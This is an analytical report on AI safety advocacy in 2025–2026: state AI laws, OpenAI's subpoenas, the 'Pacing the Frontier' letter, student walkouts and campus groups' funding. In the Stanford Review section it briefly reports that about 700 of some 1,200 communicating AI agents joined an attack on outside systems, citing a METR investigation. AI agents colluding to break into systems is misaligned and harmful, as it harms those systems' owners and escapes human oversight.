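Two state legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, introduced New York's RAISE Act. Encode says it "helped pass" the act, a weaker claim than being a formal sponsor, as it was for California's SB 53. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

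Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after a late deal with its authors. San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists had taken advantage of the long period New York governors have to decide on a bill. In their press release, the authors called the law's protections "nation-leading" and didn't mention the deal. Legislators later moved the start date to January 2027, so California's law was the only one of its kind in force for most of 2026.

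Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires the third-party audits that California had dropped. Encode says it helped to pass this law too, and that its staff stood beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it. In Revanur's view, each state law makes the next easier to pass, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent.

The three laws fit her theory reasonably well. But audits already appeared in SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the report from Newsom's working group, so Illinois legislators could have got the idea from any of them. A photograph with the governor is good evidence of access, but little evidence of who proposed the audits.

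### The fight over state laws in Congress

Congress could preempt all these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 some members of Congress tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition that defeated them. Revanur was more cautious when speaking to Qureshi, saying she was proud to have contributed "alongside allied orgs".

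Revanur's version is easier to believe. The coalition included groups with their own members and influence, from country singers worried about voice cloning to conservatives who think AI threatens the human spirit. She argues that they wouldn't all have found one another without active coordination. She may be right, but she also says that supporters of preemption were badly divided. They couldn't agree on what the proposal should contain, so it might have failed even against a weaker coalition.

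Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, has raised $125 million. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Some of the same people were behind a very successful cryptocurrency committee in 2024. Revanur thinks the same approach won't work for AI, because few voters care about cryptocurrency, whereas many now want AI regulated.

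That argument is sensible about elections, but companies can influence a law without winning elections. Although they lost the debate over whether there should be a law, they got much of what they wanted in SB 53.

The next attempt at preemption may be harder to oppose. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would turn much of the California and New York laws into federal law and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own versions. A new Commerce Department official would enforce the law, and nobody else could if that official chose not to. The bill would enact ideas Encode supported, but it would take power away from the states in which Encode has been most successful.

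Encode has also worked on narrower federal measures. In November 2024 it joined a software industry association, SIIA, in signing a letter that asked congressional leaders to finish work on AI bills that committees had already approved. SIIA published the letter as *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills 11.21.24* (2024).

Encode's clearest claim to have changed the law concerns nuclear weapons. It describes a provision of the defence act for 2025 as "our provision". Under it, AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and a launch must require positive action by the president. If Encode did propose this, the group had more influence here than it can show for SB 53. But the claim is Encode's own, and a statement from the provision's congressional sponsors would be much better evidence.

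### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, describes Calvin's experience as nerve-racking. A sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He didn't speak publicly about the subpoenas until October, after Newsom had signed the bill, because he hadn't wanted to distract from the bill.

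The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief opposing the plan. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted any documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a routine part of the lawsuit and denied that they were meant to intimidate anyone. He argued that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing who funded it, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved. Calvin answered that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". He believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He also accused the company of trying to gut SB 53 by asking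 Newsom to exempt companies that work with the federal government on AI evaluations.

OpenAI's question about Musk was reasonable, because a company is entitled to ask whether its opponent in court is paying for supposedly independent support, and Encode's published donor list is incomplete. The extent of OpenAI's demands is harder to justify. The Midas Project, another small nonprofit that criticises OpenAI, received similar demands. Its founder told Fortune that he would happily have said whether Musk funded him, but that OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

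Even if OpenAI's lawyers were not thinking of SB 53, such demands are a far greater burden on a small organisation than on OpenAI. Encode had about three staff, and one of them had to deal with a subpoena in his own name while working on the bill. Student volunteers who had worked with such a group might reasonably worry that their own messages could be demanded too.

The subpoenas seem to have helped Encode. Calvin's account went viral and brought the organisation more attention than it had ever had. Revanur, who expected to negotiate with OpenAI for years, then chose to be restrained in criticising it. Encode later claimed some credit for improving the terms of OpenAI's restructuring.

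### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to slow automated AI research across the industry.

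The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because he wanted AI companies to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could easily do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

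Because the letter asked for so little, it could attract people who disagreed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that it requests the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The Stanford Review sees the letter as part of a coordinated campaign by effective altruists and wrongly describes it as a call for the government to slow AI development.

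On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. Their request went further than the letter, which was addressed to the federal government and asked only for preparation. Eight days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

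Legislators and a chief executive were using the letter's language within seven weeks, which is probably the best evidence that Encode has helped to set an agenda. But another obvious cause was the news of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face incident, which had become public only a week before the letter. Many people would have demanded action without any letter. Amodei had also signed it, so his essay doesn't show that Encode persuaded him of anything.

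By then, Encode had a professional staff, and the letter's most influential signatories were senior employees of AI companies. The letter is therefore much better evidence of what an organisation can do six years after a student founds it than of what students can do while still studying.

### Campus groups and members who enter government

Campus safety groups barely appear in the official record of SB 53. The committee's September list of supporters includes no campus AI safety club, although Stanford and Berkeley both have well-established ones. The list's 56 entries include three versions of Encode's name, as well as the Center for Youth and AI, the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project. The University of California is also listed, as is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which holds money for many campus groups.

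Their members may still have supported or opposed the bill as individuals. The list names only organisations, so a student who phoned a senator's office would not appear. A club may avoid taking positions because its members disagree, because people could mistake its view for the university's, or because it wants new members from across the political spectrum.

Adding a name to a list of supporters is among the easiest ways to take part in politics. Campus groups teach policy far more often than they try to change it. A student who has spent eight weeks discussing liability and export controls could write a useful comment on a bill, and a group could make writing one the final project of its policy course. Members who disagreed with the majority could submit their own comments.

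Some former members have gone on to work for public bodies, including the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (from MIT's group) and the Georgia House of Representatives (from Georgia Tech's). Neither group says what these people do there. Their employment alone does not show that they have changed any policy or that they still agree with the group they joined.

SB 53 shows how much influence such a job could have, and also its limits. A legislative committee added a requirement for independent audits to the bill, and its staff wrote a long analysis explaining why the audits were needed. A former student on that staff could have had more effect on the text than a hundred students signing a letter. But the requirement was removed within two months, after the companies objected and the governor's office became involved.

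What someone can do in government also depends on the agency where they work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical expertise that Congress might want to use, but thezvi reports that the FRONTIER Act would give it no part in enforcement. Its staff could therefore be unable to stop the release of a dangerous model, even if they knew more about it than anyone else in government.

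### EffiSciences and CeSIA

The best-known example outside the United States is EffiSciences, in France. Students at the écoles normales supérieures, a small group of highly selective universities, started it to encourage research on urgent global problems. Its work on AI grew into the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a professional nonprofit in Paris.

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, CeSIA and two partner organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never use it for, and how to enforce those limits.

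Like Encode, the French centre CeSIA began with students and had its greatest reach after professionals took over. Encode, however, worked mainly on bills, whose drafts anyone can compare, while CeSIA called for an agreement that governments had yet to write. The call left governments to choose the red lines, which made it easier to sign but makes its influence harder to test. For example, if governments agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, CeSIA could reasonably claim to have raised the subject at the United Nations. It would be harder to credit the call with the rule itself, because the United States had put a similar one into law nine months before the call began.

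## The walkouts of October 2026 and who organised them

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, students in at least three American states walked out of class to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, which called the walkout, was less than two months old. Encode and CeSIA had taken their case to legislators and diplomats instead.

### Irreplaceable and its demands

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August with veterans of two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to Protos. On its homepage, it promises to win "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used, and a stake means an economy that doesn't work only for AI companies. A slowdown would prevent anyone from developing systems that pose existential risks. It is the only one of the three demands that most AI safety groups would recognise as their subject. The group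 also complains on its homepage about lost jobs, children's safety and rising electricity bills.

The walkout was an early step in a longer campaign. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with recruiting supporters in 2026 and forming a wider coalition in 2027. The group then wants to press every politician for a position during the 2028 elections. It wants the new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days, and binding federal rules to be in place by 1 January 2030. This is a realistic pace for federal legislation, but slower than the walkout's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", suggests.

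Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for the walkout, including Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch, Schools Drop ICE and several youth political groups, such as Voters of Tomorrow. Only a few, among them Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, campaign mainly on AI. Most of the others are progressive groups that already had their own members and causes.

### How a campus walkout came about

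Irreplaceable's advert, *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, sought organisers to "recruit and coach the students who lead walkouts on their own campuses". Each organiser would take on a dozen "flagship" campuses, find a possible leader for each through friends, research or campus organisations, and pitch the idea on an introductory call. The two would then meet regularly to set goals and plan tactics, and the organiser would help with unreliable teammates, objections from administrators and low sign-ups. Students elsewhere could volunteer their own campus and ask for the same coaching.

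The contracts ran for six to eight weeks from 1 September and paid $2,000 a week for full-time work. Irreplaceable's *Distributed Organizer*, a version of the advert on a political jobs board, gave the pay as $8,000 to $10,000 a month, which is roughly the same. A full contract cost $12,000 to $16,000, or about $1,000 to $1,300 per flagship campus. An organiser working 40 hours a week would have had a little over three hours a week for each flagship campus, and less after helping the other campuses. If the campaign followed this plan, students must have done most of the local work.

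Other organisations helped to run some local events, including those in Boston and at Florida A&M.

### How many campuses took part

The adverts promised walkouts on more than 100 campuses. Just before the day, Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* reported more than 50, citing Irreplaceable. WTXL reported more than 50 "locations", some of which may not have been campuses. Irreplaceable therefore seems to have recruited about half as many colleges as it planned, though this estimate predates any count of turnout.

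Local reporting confirms walkouts at far fewer campuses. Organisers in Boston expected students from seven universities, but Boston 25 News (2026) named only Northeastern on the day, where "some students walked out". Denver7 reported walkouts in Fort Collins, Denver and Golden, where students from the Colorado School of Mines walked out and then went to a public rally in Denver. With Florida A&M, that makes three named campuses in three states. Television stations can't visit every college, so the true number is probably much higher.

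None of these reports gives a turnout. A walkout of 15 students and one of 500 would each count as one location, so even a confirmed list of 50 campuses wouldn't show how many students took part.

### What the participants wanted

The people whom reporters interviewed supported the same demand for quite different reasons.

| Place | Speaker | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | Nian Farrell-Roman, student | More regulation, including of people who use AI |
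| Massachusetts State House | Matt Bach, president of the state teachers' association | Educational technology and screens in schools |
| Colorado School of Mines | Genevieve Morrison, environmental engineering student | Cheating, the climate and jobs for computing graduates |
| Downtown Denver | John Henry Williams, organiser | Data centres, and a statewide moratorium on AI |
| Florida A&M University | Adriana Clanton | Software that rejects job applicants |

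Morrison told Denver7 that many students use AI "with impunity" on tests and homework, which others find unfair. She also described computing students who had studied for four years and were entering a job market that "kind of doesn't want them".

Nobody in the table mentioned human extinction, but Irreplaceable put warnings about it near the top of its walkout page. Besides Hubinger, the page quoted Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who thinks AI "might kill everyone", and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Five interviews are a small sample, and reporters may have preferred concerns their viewers would recognise. David Green, an organiser in Boston, did mention the risk AI poses, but in general terms.

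A freeze is a useful demand for such a coalition because a student who fears unemployment and a researcher who fears extinction can both support it. They would probably disagree about when to end it. Proof that AI companies could control their systems might satisfy the researcher, but Morrison's classmates would still need jobs. Williams's statewide moratorium could reduce pressure on Colorado's electricity supply but only move the data centres to Wyoming.

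Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI with climate change, where activists disagree about a great deal but all want to slow and reverse warming. It finds little such unity among striking Hollywood writers, communities opposing a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence. The October demand was an attempt to give these groups a common aim, but it reached some audiences in a different form. Fox 5 DC told viewers in Washington that the students wanted to freeze data centre development, and mentioned a freeze on AI itself later in its report.

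### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable took its central idea from the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, which also began, at least partly, with a student. Randall Forsberg was a defence analyst and a doctoral student at MIT when she published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, according to The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026). Just over two years later, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York in support.

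The Nation's account suggests that the years of organising before the march mattered a great deal. In 1980 activists put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, where 59% of voters approved it even though Ronald Reagan carried the districts. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. Organisers also won over churches, unions and retired admirals. Irreplaceable had less than eight weeks between its launch and its walkout, so it is unsurprising that its protest was much smaller.

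Forsberg's proposal also had an advantage over "Freeze AI Now" because it applied to both superpowers, so supporters had an answer to anyone who said the Soviet Union would race ahead. Demonstrators in Boston called for a "national freeze", according to Boston 25 News, and opponents can reasonably ask what China would do in the meantime. Humans in Control, one of the partners, has a better answer, because its main goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Such an agreement would be very hard to negotiate, but it is at least the right kind of demand if the danger comes from a race.

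Conservatives have attacked the comparison. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Irreplaceable claims that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after the 1982 march, but they did not sign a major treaty on nuclear missiles until five years later, and neither government ever adopted the freeze. The march is good evidence that a simple demand can attract a crowd, but much weaker evidence that the demand will be met.

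### The August protest at OpenAI's office

Students had protested against AI companies before Irreplaceable launched. On 10 August more than 30 of them went to OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. They came from a training session run by the Sunrise Movement, the campaign group QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Some occupied the front lobby, unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. Sunrise said police arrested 13 people after two hours.

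Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any political power while technology companies were buying elections. Her complaints would also have suited the October walkout, which Sunrise joined as a partner. But the August protesters targeted a company and accepted the risk of arrest, while most October participants risked little more than missing a class.

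Sunrise's involvement reflects a change in its politics. In early 2025 it ran a campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters, and found it very hard to recruit young people. Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's executive director, says in *Rising to the Moment* that the work "felt like pulling teeth" because the campaign ignored what she saw as escalating fascism. Her complaint about OpenAI in August was also mainly about political power, a very different starting point from that of a club that studies how to align AI systems. She accused technology billionaires of spending millions to stop regulation and of sending the country towards fascism.

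### Was it astroturfing?

The evidence is strong for some parts of the charge that Protos reported and weak for others.

Irreplaceable publicly advertised its paid jobs for organisers, but the adverts didn't mention paying students who led or joined a walkout. Protos wrongly reported that each organiser would build political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. The advert assigned that work to other teams.

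Paid coordination is common in protest movements. Humans in Control (2026) openly describes a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who recruit their own teams. Its executive director, Jon Warnow, co-founded 350.org. Unions and climate groups use similar methods, and few people would call their members' anger fake for that reason.

Irreplaceable's silence about its donors is harder to defend. Protos reports that the group's privacy page lists an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors. Its homepage, plan and job adverts don't list any either. American nonprofits generally don't have to publish this information. But Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" on its homepage and asks visitors for money, while its first organisers were due to start work four days after the launch. Small donations are unlikely to have covered their contracts, so somebody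 had probably committed a larger sum beforehand. Irreplaceable should have told the students it asked to lead a protest who that was.

The most serious claim is that Irreplaceable came out of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored California's SB 1047 with Encode. As evidence, Protos notes that The Atlantic identified Jeremy Ornstein as an Irreplaceable strategist who also works at the Center. It also cites a 27 August announcement to effective altruists, in which the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced Ornstein and described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center. Protos includes no reply from Irreplaceable or the Center. One shared employee doesn't prove that the Center controls the campaign. The announcement is stronger evidence because its author was promoting Irreplaceable's work and had no obvious reason to invent the connection.

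The Center has also helped to start at least one other protest group, Humans First. Incorporation records list Center employees as the group's initial staff, and the Center lent it start-up money, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026). Townhall is a partisan conservative outlet relaying reports by Fox News Digital and NBC News. It objects that Humans First calls itself conservative although Green Party figures organised some of its protests. If both accounts are right, the Center has helped to launch one campaign for conservatives and another whose partners are mostly progressive. An organisation that thinks AI endangers everyone would naturally want support from both sides, but it should tell each side who helped to start the campaign.

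None of this shows that anyone invented the students' support, and students had reasons to be angry about AI before Irreplaceable hired its first organiser. In May 2026, graduates booed when speakers praised AI at graduation ceremonies, and students at Marquette University had petitioned against having an AI expert as their speaker. Fortune's *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (2026) links the anger partly to unemployment among recent graduates, which was at its highest in a dozen years.

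National polls suggest that many Americans support slowing AI but don't consider it a top priority. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In polling by David Shor, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, but Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. Many students could therefore have agreed with the walkout and still attended class, which may be one reason Irreplaceable fell short of 100 campuses.

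Experienced organisers often fail to draw a crowd even when they have money. Sunrise could not interest enough young people in its polluters campaign, and footage of five Humans First protests in July showed sparse attendance, according to Townhall. These cases suggest that professional staff cannot easily manufacture enthusiasm.

The charge fits Irreplaceable's description of itself better than it fits the walkouts. "We are everyday Americans, coming together" leaves out the strategists, the unnamed donors and the reported link to the Center. But Morrison's complaints about cheating at her own college don't sound as though someone in San Francisco wrote them for her.

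Humans in Control suggests judging its own volunteers by whether they stay involved and build teams that continue without close direction from staff. This is a good test, and it would work for Irreplaceable too. Paid coaches whose contracts began on 1 September would have finished between 13 and 27 October, so any campus team still meeting in late November was probably doing so without its coach.

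### Where the campus safety groups stood

No campus AI safety group is among the 18 partners. The local reports from Boston, Colorado and Florida don't mention any as organisers or objectors. Some members of the Harvard and MIT groups may have gone to the Boston rally as individuals.

The groups would have had reasons to hesitate. Harvard's group, for example, would find it harder to run a fair debate in its policy course about a pause if it had just endorsed a freeze. Irreplaceable also linked its walkout to the midterm elections, telling applicants that "Two weeks later, we will go vote", which might deter a group that wants members from both parties.

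Safety groups hope that a few students will change careers, while walkout organisers need as many students as possible for one afternoon. They recruit leaders in more similar ways, since Chin and Rodskog also look for students who might start a group.

Funding may reinforce the division. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) writes that public campaigning is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. As the founder of Humans in Control, Gates has an interest in saying so, but Kairos had received $50 million for its programmes only two months earlier. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

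Humans in Control could bring the AI safety reading groups and the walkout organisers closer together. It advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for students to help build its campus programme, and planned a day of public presentations about AI risks for 14 November. Giving one would suit someone who has just finished a reading group much better than leading a chant.

### How politicians and companies responded

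The local reports include no response to the walkout from a legislator or an AI company. In Denver, Williams addressed his demands to the governor, the mayor and the city council, but Denver7 quotes no reply from any of them. Common Dreams' coverage of the August protest includes no reply from OpenAI.

Some politicians acted weeks before the walkout, so it can't have caused their actions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, about six members of Congress attended a meeting that Nate Soares, an AI safety advocate, had arranged with one of them.

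The smaller walkout at the New Haven arts school in November got a quicker response, which its organisers disliked. That day, the school held an assembly where pupils had to discuss AI's advantages and disadvantages with the person next to them. Ash Emka, who helped plan the protest, told WSHU that nobody had informed them that the administrator brought in to lead the assembly was in charge of AI development for a group of local schools. The principal later wrote that she supported the pupils' right to express their opinions and would mark those who had walked out as absent.

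## Independence from funders, companies and universities

A campus AI safety group can spend a funder's money and still make its own decisions, just as a student newspaper can run adverts and still criticise the advertisers. An outsider can get a fair idea of how independent a group is by finding out:

- who chooses its leaders
- who decides what it does each term
- what it would lose by disagreeing with its funder
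- whether it tells people who pays for it
- where its members hope to work.

### How campus groups fare

Students choose the leaders of most groups, but funders decide which leaders to help. Each organiser applies to Pathfinder separately, so Kairos assesses the person as well as the club. Members could still elect a president whom Kairos had rejected, but she might not get a mentor. Outsiders have more say over who founds a group, because Chin and Rodskog check candidates for "mission alignment" before there are any members to vote.

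Organisers largely decide what their group does each term. Kairos offers Pathfinder Support Grants to experienced organisers, who state their goals on the application form, tick the activities they want money for and attach a budget. They don't have to say what they believe about AI or promise to use a particular reading list. The form doesn't list protests or lobbying, so an applicant who wanted money for either would have to tick "other".

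Most groups also spend the money through a charity that acts as their fiscal sponsor. American charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A group that wanted to campaign in an election would therefore need money from elsewhere, whatever Kairos thought of its views.

How much a group could lose by falling out with Kairos depends mostly on its size. A reading group that gets a few thousand dollars a year could meet in a free classroom and ask people to bring their own dinner. Harvard's and MIT's groups would probably have to give up their offices. Organisers might miss the mentors and introductions more than the money. Applicants for support grants submit a budget for one semester at a time, so Kairos could stop paying a group within months without breaking a commitment.

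Campus safety groups rarely, if ever, seem to criticise Coefficient Giving, Kairos or particular AI companies publicly. This is less worrying than it would be if they often took public positions, which they rarely do, even on AI safety bills. Individuals in the movement do criticise the funder. Oliver Habryka objected openly when Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates, and Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, has published a long complaint about the field's insularity. Coefficient Giving therefore seems to tolerate criticism from established people, but a student who wanted to call for a boycott of Anthropic would have no similar example to rely on.

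Students may also censor themselves by mistake, dropping plans that a funder would have supported. lukeprog, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he increasingly encountered misconceptions about which AI work his team would fund, even among effective altruists. If people that close to the funder guess wrong, student organisers could easily do so too.

Groups vary in how much they disclose about their funding. The Groningen group published the terms of its grant, but applicants for support grants don't have to say whether they tell their members where the money comes from. Kairos could easily fix this by requiring every group it funds to disclose that funding on its website.

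Kairos handles applicants' personal data better because it gives them a real choice. They can let it share their details with recruiters, people who analyse funding, both or neither, and Kairos promises that their answer won't affect their application.

### The Harvard Salient on paid organisers

In November 2026 The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, accused national EA organisations of turning Harvard into an "ideological conversion institute". It mainly criticised Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism (HUEA), a different club from Harvard's AI safety group, AISST. But it also criticised Kairos, and its complaint could apply to any club with paid outside help.

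A first-year student at a club dinner will usually assume that the person in the next seat is another student. If that person is a graduate whose job is to interest students in effective altruism, the student ought to know. In a 2023 job advert, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that one reason to work with students is that they are often "reflecting on their values and worldviews" and planning their futures. That is a sensible reason to hold discussions at universities, but it might also make students unusually easy to influence. The Salient alleges that paid organisers attend classes, try to change what professors teach and effectively run clubs that claim to belong to students.

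The charge centres on the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), whose two founders advise HUEA, according to the Salient. NEST advertised on the *Opportunities Board*, a job site for effective altruists, for an on-site community builder to work with students in one of five American cities, including Boston. The salary was $90,000 to $110,000 a year, so the Salient's phrase "six-figure salaries" is accurate for the upper half of the range.

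Sarah Bluhm, one of NEST's two presidents, told the magazine that NEST only provides advice and resources, that student leaders choose their own officers and programme, and that attending classes isn't part of any NEST job. But Matt Reardon, the other president, said community builders might also arrange speakers, organise food, or meet students individually to recommend readings. He didn't object to their attending classes where they were welcome, though he didn't see it as an obvious part of the role.

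The Salient calls this "double-speak", which is too harsh, since something can be outside a job description without being forbidden. Reardon's answer still matters more than Bluhm's, because recommending readings gives someone some influence over what students think, while booking a speaker they have already chosen just helps them. The best evidence of independence would be a case where HUEA's officers turned down a NEST suggestion and faced no consequences, but neither the magazine nor NEST provides one.

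Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism describes itself as a recognised, student-run organisation, and its 2025 board page listed an undergraduate as president. Its officers didn't respond to the Salient's request for comment.

The dates also weaken the magazine's account of how effective altruism grew at Harvard. Reardon introduced NEST in *Building Ideas-First EA* in June 2026, but the Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* had already quoted a student in 2023 who called the movement a huge trend on campus. The Centre for Effective Altruism could have contributed to that growth, since it recruited Campus Specialists to increase the number of talented students applying EA principles. But according to the Centre's *Campus Specialist*, that role had closed by February 2025, so the Salient may be describing some jobs that no longer exist.

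### Was there an ideological test?

The Salient says that EA organisations attract students with offers of careers and then help only those who profess "absolute fidelity" to the movement. It cites the pledges that these organisations encourage students to make as evidence. An organisation that counts pledges has a reason to favour students who seem likely to sign, but a pledge made after joining isn't a condition of entry. Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism does select students for its seven-week fellowship, according to its *There are lots of ways to join…*, and fellows can get coaching afterwards. The selection could include an undisclosed ideological test, and publishing the criteria would help to show whether it does.

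Steven Pinker, a psychology professor and one of HUEA's faculty advisers, told the magazine that he knew of no ideological test for the club's fellowships. He also didn't know about its connection to NEST, and said the club doesn't consult him about its decisions. He wouldn't necessarily have heard about a test, so his answer is weak evidence that there wasn't one. He said he would step down if he thought the club cared more about longtermism and "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy.

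NEST seems to dislike attracting students with jobs. Reardon describes it as supporting "ideas-first" organisers rather than "careers-first" ones. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he writes that NEST will work with five to ten university groups and hold three workshops, and that he hopes to save the soul of the movement. The title suits critics who think EA is a religion. Still, telling students openly that you want to change their minds is more honest than offering them career advice and raising the philosophy later.

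The Salient's charge is weak when applied to money for existing AI safety clubs, since Kairos's grant form has no question about beliefs, but it is stronger for new clubs. A student who understood the arguments about AI catastrophe but rejected them would probably fail Chin and Rodskog's check for mission alignment. The check is reasonable if Chin and Rodskog want to start AI safety clubs. It would be a problem only if a club started this way presented itself as a neutral forum on AI.

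### The Stanford Review on a coordinated slowdown

In October 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the much larger claim that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face incident, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as parts of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI development. The article misdescribes the letter and relies on several details that are wrong or doubtful.

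| The Review's claim | What else is known |
|---|---|
| More than 1,200 AI agents colluded to break into outside systems | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's August 2026 investigation |
| Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute | He co-founded it, but the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president |
| Jason Crawford is an effective altruist | He is best known for promoting faster technological progress |

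The best evidence for coordination concerns Coxon. The Review reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode was among three people who reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. This suggests that Coxon planned his publicity and that some people probably knew in advance. But anyone who leaves a famous company to warn the public would be sensible to talk to a newspaper first. This evidence doesn't show that the same people planned the letter, let alone that they took advantage of a security incident that OpenAI's own agents had caused.

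Most of the remaining evidence is about connections between people. The Review lists past jobs, shared donors, accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and former romantic partners. People with the same friends and funders may well reach the same conclusions, but they can do so without having planned it.

The Review's account also doesn't easily explain why some groups disagreed. It includes Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act in its sequence of events and notes that Anthropic ranks first among his campaign contributors. But prominent AI safety groups had fiercely opposed a different proposal, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, because it would have overridden state laws in return for federal safety rules. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that one of these groups ran adverts against Trahan. A well-coordinated network would probably not have attacked a sponsor of its own legislation.

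The Review would have had a stronger case if it had concentrated on the people who investigated the incident. METR and Redwood Research presented their report as independent, and they were independent of OpenAI. But they had friends and former colleagues in the organisations that wanted to slow AI down, and Redwood shared some donors with those organisations. Readers should know about these ties, just as they would want to know if an investigator had once worked for OpenAI. The ties don't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI also published its own report.

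The Review uses adults' student activities as evidence against them, though it doesn't accuse any campus AI safety group. It notes that METR's founder started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015 and that one of the investigators co-founded EA Berkeley. A student who joins such a club out of curiosity could find the membership cited in a similar article years later. That seems unfair to someone who may have left soon after joining, and it might put some students off joining.

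### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't genuine and blamed it on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations worried about AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, above all Moskovitz, and estimated that they had given more than $1 billion.

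Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that the money is concentrated. Sacks went further and claimed that it had changed public opinion, citing the 83% of people surveyed in China who thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in so many ways, including their newspapers and job markets, that the gap is almost no evidence of philanthropy's influence. Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried among the network's backers, although FTX had collapsed three years earlier.

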